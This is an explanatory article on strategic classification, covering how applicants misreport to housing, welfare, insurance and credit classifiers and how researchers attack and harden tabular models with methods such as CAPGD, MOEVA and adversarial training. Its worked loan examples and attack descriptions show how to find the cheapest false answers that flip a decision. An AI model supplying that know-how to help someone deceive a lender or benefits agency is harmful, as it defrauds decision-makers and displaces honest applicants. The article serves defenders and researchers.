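# Defending Classifiers Against False Information from Their Users

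## Classifiers that rely on what people say about themselves

A classifier is a procedure that assigns each case to a category, such as "approve" or "refuse". Lenders, welfare agencies, insurers and hospitals use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit, a policy or a treatment. Many of the facts behind these decisions come from the people seeking these things, who have a reason to give false answers when doing so would help them. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 2000s, first as a branch of computer security and later as "strategic classification". Economists had already studied related problems, such as tax evasion, for decades.

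In every setting below, the applicant is the person who supplies data about themselves and receives a decision based on it. The decision-maker is the lender, agency, insurer or service that runs the classifier.

### Features, scores and thresholds

A classifier's inputs, such as income, age and number of past evictions, are called features. Many classifiers combine them into one number, the score, and compare it with a cut-off, the threshold. Applicants whose score reaches the threshold get one decision, and everyone else gets another.

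A simple example is the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), a questionnaire that communities across the United States have used to rank homeless people for scarce housing. Version 2.0, which OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2015) prints in full, usually takes less than seven minutes and gives a score from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more leads to an assessment for permanent supportive housing, 4 to 7 to an assessment for a lighter programme called rapid re-housing, and anything lower to no housing help. One question is whether drink or drugs have ever made the person lose a place to stay, and another is whether they will make it hard to keep one. A "yes" to either adds a point for substance use, and people who also have points for physical and mental health get one more. A single adult who truthfully scores 6, including both health points, can therefore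 reach 8 with one false "yes". OrgCode announced in 2020 that it was starting to withdraw the tool, according to the National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022), but the Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025) still describes it as one part of San Diego's assessment.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) uses the example of homeless services to distinguish "self-reported" features from "known" ones. An answer about drug use is self-reported because its value comes from the applicant alone. The agency gets known features, such as past welfare payments, from government files, so the applicant cannot change them by answering differently. If a file from an employer, a bank or a public body covers the same fact as an answer, the file is an independent record of that fact.

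In August 2020, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began basing most of its housing assessments on records instead of people's answers. The tool that replaced the VI-SPDAT uses data on shelter stays, jail, benefits and medical treatment to give each person a score from 1 to 10. One measure of how well such a score predicts an event is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who later experiences the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%. For jail bookings within a year, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) reports an AUC of 72%, compared with 57% for the VI-SPDAT.

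Records have gaps, though. *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the department's methodology report, lists treatment for substance use and drug-related charges among the features, but such records miss drug use that never led to a clinic or a court. In about 5% of cases, the county expects to have too little history to compute a score. Staff then go back to a questionnaire that again includes questions about drugs and alcohol, and that predicts jail bookings with an AUC of 70%. People's own answers evidently carry a good deal of information, which a decision-maker loses by discarding them to guard against lies.

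### False reports and real changes

A misreport is a false value that an applicant reports to get a better decision. Many wrong answers don't fit this definition. For *A Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*, Brown, Fyall and colleagues (2021) interviewed tenants, staff and policy leaders in King County, Washington, about a housing system that then relied on the VI-SPDAT. They heard of people who hid illness or drug use out of pride or distrust, which lowered their chances of getting housing. One tenant denied things the first time because he had learned not to share them with strangers.

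Which lie helps an applicant depends on the scoring rule. An applicant gains by claiming a drug problem under the VI-SPDAT, but might gain by denying one if an agency instead scored people on how likely they were to keep a home. A King County tenant could not tell which kind of rule applied, and wondered whether admitting problems would show need or make a person look hard to house.

Applicants can also make a genuine improvement, which is a real change in their circumstances made to obtain a better decision, such as paying off a debt or finishing a course. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between this and misreporting with Medicare Advantage, the American programme in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker members. An insurer can look after its high-risk members and so reduce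 its costs, or it can inflate their diagnosis codes. Inflated codes have led to an estimated $50 billion in overpayments. The paper distinguishes the two by the later effects that only a real change has. For instance, a false diagnosis of diabetes does not lead to the medical costs of having the disease.

A true report can also mislead. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) start from the finding that pupils from homes with many books do better at school. If a school chose its pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads. The reported number would be accurate, but the child would be no better prepared. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) call a response gaming if it changes only the prediction, and improvement, in a narrower sense of the word, if it also changes the outcome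 that the classifier is meant to predict. Classical models assumed that no response changes the outcome, an assumption that *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops. An inspector who visited the home would find the books, so checking whether reports are true helps against misreports but does not fix a badly chosen feature.

False data can do damage when a classifier is making decisions or when it is being trained. At decision time, a misreport can affect the result of the application that contains it. During training, when a computer fits the rule to past cases, false entries in those cases alter the rule for everyone who applies afterwards. Security researchers call the first evasion and the second poisoning, and both terms appear in the OECD summary of a taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. False answers given at decision time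 can also end up in later training data. Allegheny County's analysts built the fallback questionnaire from old VI-SPDAT answers, which people had given while those answers still counted towards housing, so any exaggeration in them could have passed into the new weights.

### Who supplies false data, and what they know

An individual applicant usually relies on rumour and experience. Staff in King County told Brown and colleagues that some people overstated their problems based on "word on the street". One tenant didn't begin to understand what the questions were meant to find out until about the fourth attempt.

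Some applicants are coached by people who know the rule better than they do. In King County, the coaches included some of the assessors who filled in the questionnaire. One tenant recalled assessors saying that a score of 16 or 17 gave a good chance of housing, and admitted answering with that in mind. Some assessors repeated the assessment until the person reached a priority score. As far as the interviews show, they did this to get clients housed, and a decision-maker who expects only greedy applicants will overlook them. The study covered 56 people in one county in 2019, so it shows that coaching happened but not how often. Several tenants knew that higher scores helped but said they had not exaggerated.

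An organised fraud ring files many applications for profit, often under invented or borrowed identities. Hardt and colleagues point out that an outsider can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Because a ring files so many applications, it can change one detail at a time and compare the results, while an honest applicant sees only one.

Security researchers grade an attacker's knowledge as black-box, grey-box or white-box, the labels used in a NIST presentation by Vassilev. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's decisions, a grey-box attacker knows part of its rule, and a white-box attacker knows the whole rule. The tenant who had a target score but no scoring sheet had grey-box knowledge. Medicare Advantage insurers have close to white-box knowledge, because the government publishes the model that sets their payments.

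### The rule and the response

Hardt and colleagues modeled the situation as a game with two moves. The decision-maker first publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects each possible set of features. An applicant whose true features are *x* may then present *x′* instead, at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). The decision-maker's payoff is the share of applicants who get the decision their true features deserve when the rule is applied to the features they present. A rule that was right about 95 of 100 past applicants can do much worse once the next 100 have read it.

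The function *c* is the manipulation cost, which is the money, effort or risk it takes for an applicant to change an input by a given amount. An applicant's best response is the *x′* that maximizes *f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*), the value of the decision minus the cost of getting it. Applicants whom the rule already accepts change nothing. The rest look for the lowest-cost set of features that would pass, and present it if the cost is less than the value of acceptance to them.

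How well this describes real people depends largely on the cost function. Models in this field often assign a higher cost to a large change than to a small one, which suits a parent who has to buy each book. Estornell and colleagues argue that this suits social services poorly, because a big lie on a form takes no more effort than a small one, and applicants hold back because somebody might investigate. The model also assumes that everyone calculates whether lying is worthwhile, so the King County tenants who declined to exaggerate fit only if it assigns them a high private cost for lying.

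Hardt and colleagues assume that the classifier's rule is published, although few lenders publish their scoring formulas. They argue that secrets leak and that the law sometimes requires disclosure. It is also cautious to assume that a fraud ring knows the rule.

Whom a successful lie harms also depends on whether the decision rule limits how many people are accepted. A lender can accept everyone above a threshold, but a housing agency has to stop when the units run out. It takes the households with the highest scores, so a successful misreport pushes another household off the list. In 2019 Allegheny County had roughly 800 units for more than 2,000 assessed households.

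### A lender with no checks

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an example that can be worked by hand. A lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets, each with a weight of 1. Applicants can raise their income or overstate it. They can earn the credential but cannot forge it, and they can overstate their assets but have no honest way to increase them. One applicant is one point short of the threshold and values acceptance at 1 and rejection at 0. Nobody verifies what applicants report.

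| Route to the missing point | Is the report true? | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income | Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Earn the credential | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fake income | No | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fake assets | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The applicant's best response is to fake only assets, which costs 0.2. Combining half a point of false income with half a point of false assets would cost 0.25. When every extra unit costs the same as the last, an applicant always does best to use only the lowest-cost route.

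The lender now accepts an applicant whose circumstances have not changed. Many other applicants also have a reason to lie, because at 0.2 a point, anyone less than five points short of the threshold gains by inventing assets. The threshold is in effect five points lower for people willing to lie than for honest applicants.

The lender could give assets less weight. At a weight of one quarter, the applicant would have to invent four units to make up the point, at a cost of 0.8. Faking income, still at a cost of 0.3, would then be the best route, so the lender would have to cut the weight on income too. Each cut gives honest applicants less credit for their real income and savings. Estornell and colleagues proved an extreme version of this. When lies cost nothing and there are no audits, the only fixed scoring rule that gives nobody a reason to lie is one that ignores self-reported features.

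Without the two false routes, the same applicant would earn the credential and still come out 0.4 ahead. So whether this person cheats or improves depends on what the lender verifies, and an audit that makes faking risky enough can lead them to earn the credential instead.

### Checks and their errors

Detection means inferring from the submitted data alone that a report is probably false. An audit is an investigation that establishes whether one applicant's claims are true, and it takes resources. Cross-checking means automatically comparing reported values with independent records.

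Two rates describe how well a check works. Its sensitivity is the share of false reports it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest reports it leaves unflagged. A false flag is an honest report that the check flags. If a check produces a suspicion score, lowering the threshold for flagging catches more false reports but also produces more false flags.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 100 of them misreport. A check with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 80 of the false reports and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged applicants are honest. Now suppose that applicants learn about the check and adapt, so that only 20 of the next 1,000 misreport. The same check flags 16 false reports and 49 honest ones. About three quarters of the flagged applicants are now honest, even though the check's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

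## How people learn the rule and change their answers

Real applicants start out knowing less than the borrower in the lender example, who knew every weight and every cost. They have to find out which answers affect the decision, decide which of those they can safely change, and choose a value that will work and still be believable. How much they know affects what their false answers look like.

### How the rule gets out

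The questions alone reveal part of the rule. In many poorer countries most households file no tax return, so governments estimate poverty with a "proxy means test". Interviewers ask what a home's roof is made of or whether the family has a refrigerator, and a formula predicts the family's income from the answers. Governments usually keep the formula secret, but families hear the questions and can guess that owning a refrigerator will raise their predicted income.

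People learn other parts of the rule through the law and from those who sell or share advice. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point out that European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. They also found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Some of these sites presumably advise people to pay their bills on time, which would actually make them more creditworthy.

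Applicants can also learn the rule from the decisions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose stated monthly income is below a secret cut-off somewhere between $0 and $10,240. A person who states $5,120 and gets the loan knows that the cut-off is no higher than that. Each further application can halve the remaining range, so after ten applications in total the person knows the cut-off to within $10. This works only if the lender lets the same person, or the same fraud ring, try again with a different figure.

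In Colombia the scoring formula reached local officials directly. From 1994 the country scored households from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Municipalities carried out the interviews and processed the answers. At first many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before local elections. Some time after July 1997, municipal administrators received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet.

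Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. From 1998, many families scored just below the eligibility cut-off of 47 and far fewer just above it, and this difference grew over the following years. They found no such difference when they applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had benefits at stake. A recession in 1999 might have made more families poor, but it would not have made their scores cluster just below 47.

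The recorded answers mostly added up to the recorded scores, so whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers and let the computer calculate the result. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of them below the cut-off, compared with only half of people in the 1993 survey.

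This evidence points mainly to officials. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk handled all 45,000 of those interviews, and the drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. Applicants may have lied too, and there were stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. But penalizing applicants for false answers would have missed much of the problem, and might have punished families who had told the truth.

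Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite later research documenting that individuals manipulated that version, so secrecy did not end the problem. The government has since begun comparing people's answers with 34 public and private databases, according to Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group.

### Which answers people change

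An experiment in Indonesia shows how selective people can be. The government uses a census of poorer households to decide who gets cash transfers and health insurance. It explains this purpose at public meetings but has never published the formula. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) arranged for the 2015 census of 25 million households to ask about flat-screen televisions in some provinces, chosen at random, and about the number of rooms in the home in the rest. A second pair of questions, about phone SIM cards and modern toilets, varied in the same way.

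Banerjee and colleagues also checked a separate national survey of nearly 300,000 households, which is not used to award benefits. About six months after the census, households in the provinces with the television question were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a flat-screen set. Only 11% of households reported owning one, so this was a drop of about 15%. Shops in those provinces had not sold fewer televisions, and sales would have had to fall by 61% to explain the drop in reported ownership. They estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from households misreporting what they owned. A year later the difference had disappeared.

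The other three questions had no measurable effect. A family can hide a television under a tarpaulin, but an interviewer who walks through the house will see the rooms and the toilet. When Banerjee and colleagues added each item to a reconstruction of the formula, hiding a television also raised the chance of qualifying more, by 12 percentage points for many owners, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. SIM cards are easy to hide, but they are so common that owning one is barely a sign of wealth. The researchers call this explanation speculative, though it fits the idea that applicants weigh the gain from a lie against the risk of someone noticing. In a Kenyan experiment on phone use, Björkegren and colleagues likewise found that outgoing calls and messages were easier for people to manipulate than incoming ones.

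Embarrassment can also lead people to make themselves look better off than they are. *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compared what applicants to a Mexican anti-poverty programme said they owned with what the programme found when it sent someone to their homes. About 80% of vehicle owners had not reported their vehicle, according to a Wilson Center account of a talk on the research. But nearly 40% of applicants without a toilet said that they had one, which could have lost them the benefit. Larger benefits made people more likely to hide possessions and less likely to invent them. A programme that assumed everyone was hiding something would be hardest on the families who were ashamed of having too little.

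An interviewer can't see whether someone smokes, and life insurers charge smokers more, so applicants have a reason to deny it. Lung transplant centres are stricter and treat smoking as grounds for refusing a transplant, but they can check the answer with a test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. *High prevalence of falsely declaring nicotine abstinence in lung transplant candidates* reports that almost 15% of candidates tested positive, and that about 85% of those who smoked or used nicotine products had not reported it accurately. The rate of misreporting could well be lower among insurance applicants, because a person who might die without a transplant has a far stronger motive to lie than one who faces a higher premium.

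A positive cotinine test does not prove that a patient smokes. Nicotine patches also produce cotinine, so a patient who has given up cigarettes can test positive. In *Beyond trust* (2026), 110 of 574 candidates tested positive, but 33 of them had cotinine levels that suggested they had only breathed in other people's smoke.

### How far people go

An applicant who knows the cut-off can change only as many answers as needed to reach it. Viewed on its own, a family that lied to get a score of 46 looks no different from one that got it honestly. Researchers could see the manipulation in Colombia only when they compared millions of scores.

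People who don't know the cut-off have to guess, and may change their answers much more than they need to. Dorata, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, interviewed 12 people aged 18 to 26 about mental health assessments in the UK. One had been given a form that asked him to rate his feelings from 1 to 10, and he put 10 for almost everything because he thought a lower score would not get him support. Others spoke of exaggerating so that the service would understand how bad things were, and a few called the routine questionnaires very easy to manipulate.

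The same people could also have reasons to hide symptoms. One woman said she was "lying through my teeth" about her risk of harming herself, because she expected the truth to put her in hospital. Another participant said that people deny self-harm in face-to-face assessments to avoid being sent to an emergency department. So a young person may try to report enough distress to qualify for therapy but not enough danger to be sent to hospital.

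The interviews covered 12 volunteers, most of them recruited through charities' mailing lists, so they cannot show how common any of this is. They do suggest a drawback of keeping the cut-off secret. If people answer 10 to everything because they can't see the cut-off, their forms look like those of the most severely ill. A service that distrusts extreme answers will then distrust the patients who need it most.

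### When the answer is a piece of writing

Some applications ask for a cover letter or personal statement. Tailoring one to the job used to take time, so employers could learn something from whether an applicant had done it. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative when the effort is easier for suitable applicants than for unsuitable ones, so suitable applicants do more of it. Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation can improve predictions for this reason.

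An AI writing tool removes most of the effort of writing a letter. The letter may contain no false statements, in which case it isn't a misreport. Like the unread books in the school example, it is real but no longer distinguishes one applicant from another.

Two studies measured the loss on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to grade how closely proposals for coding jobs addressed the advertisement. Before the public had access to such models, tailoring a proposal better by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. After March 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15, counting only proposals that the employer had probably considered.

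The change was larger than those two figures suggest, because grades had become more spread out by 2024 and a standard deviation covered more points on the scale. The estimates imply that each point was worth roughly $9 before and $3 after. The link between grades and effort had also changed. Workers who spent longer on a proposal used to produce a better-tailored one, but among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to get lower grades.

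*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, revised November 2026) studies the launch of that tool in April 2023. The tool wrote a tailored letter with one click, and only workers on certain paid plans could use it. The study covers 5.8 million bids from the months before and after the launch, and measures tailoring by how much a letter's wording overlaps with the advertisement's. Using the tool raised this overlap by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it helped workers who had previously sent generic letters the most.

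The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell the two kinds apart, so people who wrote their own letters got less credit for the work. Employers turned instead to the site's reputation score, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. That score depends on past jobs, so the shift may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

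The human employers in these studies adjusted within a month, but a classifier trained on older letters would keep rewarding good tailoring until someone retrained it. Cui and colleagues' data end in September 2023, and language models write much better now, so letters today probably reveal even less.

### When false answers lead to worse decisions

These changes in what people submit do not by themselves measure harm. The Indonesian study found no loss in targeting, but its design could not have revealed one. The government never used the added questions in its formula, and the survey in which people reported fewer televisions does not decide who gets benefits. Any damage would have been to official statistics, because the government uses the survey to calculate poverty rates.

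Even if the formula had counted televisions, most of the lies would not have changed the decision. Hiding a television would have raised a household's chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, so only about one lie in eight would have turned a refusal into an acceptance.

Two studies of cover letters conflict less than they seem to, since a market can fill the same number of jobs with different people. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall numbers of workers hired and jobs completed. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals, and found that the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5% in the simulation. Wages fell by 5%, which Cui and colleagues did not observe, but the simulation assumed a complete loss of the signal,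 and the real loss in 2023 was partial.

Decisions certainly changed in Colombia, where Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores altered, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. They also ask whether this did harm. Lowering the scores did some good if the formula had wrongly excluded poor families, but if mayors picked families for their votes, the money could have gone to people in greater need. The link with close elections makes the second explanation more likely, but we can't confirm it from the records, because somebody may have changed the answers that would show how poor these families were.

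One participant in the British interviews said their main problem was loneliness, which the questionnaire did not ask about. If someone in that position exaggerates the symptoms that do count, the decision may likewise become more accurate, even though the form becomes less so.

The effect of exaggeration on a whole service depends on who exaggerates. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for treatment and 300 of them need it. When everyone answers honestly, a service using a crude questionnaire turns away 60 of the 300 and accepts 70 people who don't need treatment, which makes 130 wrong decisions. Now suppose that 50 of the people it would have turned away exaggerate and get in. The number of wrong decisions falls to 100 if 40 of them need treatment, but rises to 160 if only 10 do. If both kinds of error matter equally, exaggeration does more harm than good when fewer than half of the people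 it lets in need treatment.

This assumes that the service can treat everyone it accepts. If places are limited, as in housing for homeless people, the decision is better only if the person who exaggerated needs the place more than the one who lost it.

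## Attacks found by algorithm, and training against them

The Indonesian families who hid their televisions had to guess which answer mattered. A computer program can search for it by altering a record repeatedly until the classifier's decision flips. Security researchers call a record altered this way an adversarial example. They first made adversarial examples from images, where changes too small for people to see can make a classifier mistake one object for another. They later turned to tabular data, in which each case is a row of named fields, like the answers on a loan form. A fraud ring could run such a program, but a lender can run it first on its own classifier and then train the classifier to resist the attacks the program finds.

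### Why methods built for images fail on forms

The pixels of an image are all numbers of the same kind, and an attack can change any of them slightly. A loan form mixes numbers, categories and yes/no answers. Software usually stores a category as a row of zeros with a single one, so a tenant might be (1, 0, 0) and a homeowner (0, 1, 0). An attack designed for images treats these as ordinary numbers and may set the tenant entry to 0.6, which is not a valid value. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on 1,000 records of network traffic, an image attack produced values as high as 247,739 in a category field that should hold only zeros and ones. A version of the attack adapted to tables kept the category valid.

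Fields also have to agree with each other. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from its size, interest rate and length, and a lender's software can reject a record in which the four don't match. Applicants can't change some fields. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) prepared a credit dataset from the American online lender Lending Club and treated 19 fields as fixed because the lender controls them. Researchers often leave out the rules that link fields. A systematic review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), found 28 studies that enforced them, fewer than for any other kind of rule.

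Image attacks keep their changes too small for a person to notice. They measure the size of a change as a distance between rows of numbers, which works poorly for forms. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that switching a category always moves a record by the same large distance. Changing a number can flip the decision while moving the record much less. A program with a tight limit on distance therefore leaves categories unchanged, even though an applicant can pick a different loan purpose with one click.

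*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) proposes measuring each change to an input by what it costs the attacker, which is the manipulation cost from the earlier lender example. There is no good way to judge whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is more noticeable than sending it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone, and a fraudster has no reason to compare the changes that way.

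### The lowest-cost change that works

An attacker whose true record is *x* wants the record *x′* that flips the decision at the lowest cost. In symbols, the problem is to

minimize *c*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = accept and *x′* ∈ *V*(*x*),

where *c* is the manipulation cost, *f* is the decision rule and *V*(*x*) is the set of valid records that this applicant could submit. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe validity with four kinds of rule. These state which fields nobody can change, the highest and lowest values of the rest, whether each field takes whole numbers, decimals or categories, and which fields must agree. Many programs solve a slightly easier problem. They set a budget, ε, and look for any valid record that costs no more than ε and gets accepted.

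Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 50 points. It adds 10 points for each $1,000 of monthly income and 5 if the loan is for home repairs. It subtracts 5 for each missed payment and 40 times the debt ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. The threshold is 50. One applicant earns $2,000 a month, pays $1,000 a month on debts, has missed two payments and wants the money for a holiday. The debt ratio is 0.5, so the score is 50 + 20 − 10 − 20 = 40.

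An image attack might erase the two missed payments, which would add the ten points needed, but the lender gets that number from a credit bureau. It might halve the debt ratio and leave income and debts alone, but the lender's software calculates the ratio itself. Suppose that three false answers remain possible, at these costs:

| False answer | New debt ratio | Points gained | Cost | Points per dollar |
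|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say the loan is for home repairs | 0.5 | 5 | $10 | 0.50 |
| Leave out $250 of monthly debt payments | 0.375 | 5 | $25 | 0.20 |
| Add $500 to monthly income | 0.4 | 9 | $60 | 0.15 |

The cheapest attack combines the first two, which together cost $35 and bring the score to exactly 50. Leaving out $500 of debt payments would also work but cost $50. The false income is the most expensive of the three and still leaves the applicant one point short.

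### How programs find the change

An attacker with white-box knowledge of a neural network can calculate its gradient, which shows how much a small change in each field would move the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers, changes the record slightly in the direction that most helps the attacker, brings it back within the limit on changes if it has gone over, and repeats.

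For forms, Simonetto and colleagues developed a version called CAPGD. It subtracts a penalty for every rule the altered record breaks, and after each step it repairs the record by recalculating any field that depends on others. In the example, a false income gains only 5 points while the debt ratio stays at 0.5, but 9 once the program updates the ratio. CAPGD also halves its step when progress stalls, and starts from both the true record and a random one nearby.

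These details greatly affect how well an attack works. On the Lending Club data, a neural network called RLN correctly identified 68.3% of the loans that went bad. An older attack that also used penalties, but moved in steps of preset size, left this figure unchanged. CAPGD cut it to 0.2%, according to Simonetto and colleagues. A lender that had tested only with the older attack would have wrongly thought its classifier was safe.

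Sometimes nobody has written down the rules that a valid record must follow. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes a three-step attack for this case, called CaFA. It first looks for rules that hold throughout existing data, then alters the record field by field. Finally, it uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of logical conditions, to make the altered record valid again.

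A fraud ring rarely knows the classifier's gradient, and some classifiers, including those made of decision trees, don't have a useful one. Kireev and colleagues' attack needs only the score. It starts from the true record, tries every valid change to a single field, keeps the one that raises the score most per dollar, and repeats. On the loan record above, it would change the purpose first and the debts second. In the median case, the attack it found cost no more than the cheapest possible one, though a few cost over 100 times as much.

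MOEVA, another search method, imitates evolution. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that best fool the classifier with small changes and few broken rules. It often succeeds but is slow, so Simonetto and colleagues combined it with CAPGD in the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone and beat every other attack in 17 of 20 comparisons. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) presents a method that fools a credit classifier about as often as earlier constrained attacks but breaks the rules between fields far less.

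Someone who sees only "approve" or "refuse" can still attack the classifier. A common method starts from a record that the lender accepts and moves it towards the applicant's true record, keeping each change that still gets "approve". *Boundary on the Table* (2025) adapts this method to records with different types of fields. Like the earlier search for a secret income cut-off, the method works only if the lender allows many tries.

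### Training on altered records

The most common defence is adversarial training. At each round of training, a program attacks the current classifier, labels the altered records with their true outcomes and adjusts the classifier to get them right. Formally, training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average of

max loss(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x′*), *y*) over all *x′* ∈ *V*(*x*) with *c*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε,

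where *y* is the true outcome and the loss measures how wrong the classifier is. If the applicant in the example would have defaulted, the record with the false purpose and the missing $250 goes back into training marked "default". The classifier learns to give less weight to loan purpose and stated debts, which costs honest applicants credit, as it did when the earlier lender cut its weights.

This approach is slow for decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions such as "Is income above $3,000?" Computing the exact attack on a group of trees can take up to an hour for one record. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, built the defence into the choice of questions instead. An expert first states how far an attacker could realistically raise or lower each field. The two limits can differ, since it is easier to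 strip a digital signature from malware than to add one from Microsoft. For every possible cut-off, the program finds the records that an attacker could push across it and places each on whichever side makes the cut-off perform worse. It then chooses the cut-off that performs best under these conditions.

One example has six records ordered by one field, the first four from one class and the last two from the other. A cut-off between the fourth and fifth classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can push both of those records across it, leaving four correct. A cut-off between the third and fourth gets the fourth record wrong, but an attacker can't push any record across it, so it classifies five correctly with or without an attack. In a test on Twitter spam, the best version of the method made evasion 10.6 times as costly as ordinary training did. Training against larger changes generally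 lowered accuracy and increased false alarms, and it didn't always make the trees harder to evade.

Both methods can use the same budget for every attacker, but a person seeking a large loan will spend more on lying than one seeking a small loan. Kireev and colleagues therefore give each training record its own budget, equal to the attacker's gain from the decision minus the smallest profit that would make the attack worthwhile. If the loan in the worked example is worth $200 to the applicant, and the applicant would lie for any profit at all, training has to cover changes costing up to $200.

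They compared their defences with simply dropping every field that the attacker can change. Dropping those fields stops the attack completely, so a less accurate defence has no point. For detecting Twitter bots, it reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so robust training had little to gain. For card-payment fraud, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%. For home loans, where they assumed that applicants could change 28 of 33 fields, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not much better than chance.

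Training with individual budgets worked better on the home loans than training with one budget for all. Even when it covered only attacks worth at least $1 million in profit, it cut the attacker's success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. Training with a single budget helped little, and in one setting the attacker's profit rose. Each successful attack on an undefended classifier gained $400,000 to $600,000. These figures are so large that they seem to include most of the loan as profit, as if the borrower never meant to repay. An applicant who exaggerates to get a loan and then repays it gains far less.

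### Results on credit data

In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues used CAA to test more than 200 combinations of network and training method on five datasets, including one from Lending Club. They attacked only the cases whose classification someone would want to change, which in the Lending Club data are the loans that went bad. The table shows the percentage of bad loans that each network identified without an attack ("clean") and after an attack.

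| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The five networks perform almost equally well on clean data, but that performance does not predict how well they withstand attacks. Adversarial training greatly improved TabTransformer and RLN but ruined STG and TabNet, and TabNet no longer identified any bad loans. Adding synthetic records to the training data sometimes helped. The simplest method, which combines half the fields of one real record with half the fields of another from the same class, most often gave the best protection.

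These percentages leave out the people a lender wrongly refuses, so a classifier that rejected everybody would score 100% in every column. Wrongful refusals can be common, as results for newer models on the same loans show. A tabular foundation model learns from large numbers of artificial tables before it sees any real ones. The lender then gives it past cases with their outcomes, known as the context, and it classifies new applicants without further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* that one such model, TabPFNv2, identified 60% of bad loans. Only 34% of the loans it marked as bad were bad, so about two thirds of the borrowers it would have refused went on to repay.

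CAA cut the share of bad loans that TabPFNv2 identified from 59.7% to 9.0%, and the share that TabICL, a similar model, identified from 59.6% to 10.2%. Not all older methods did better. The share for XGBoost, a widely used program that combines decision trees, fell from 67.9% to 10.3%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that TabPFN outperformed XGBoost on average under eight kinds of disturbance, but some of those corrupted the training data rather than the applicant's own record.

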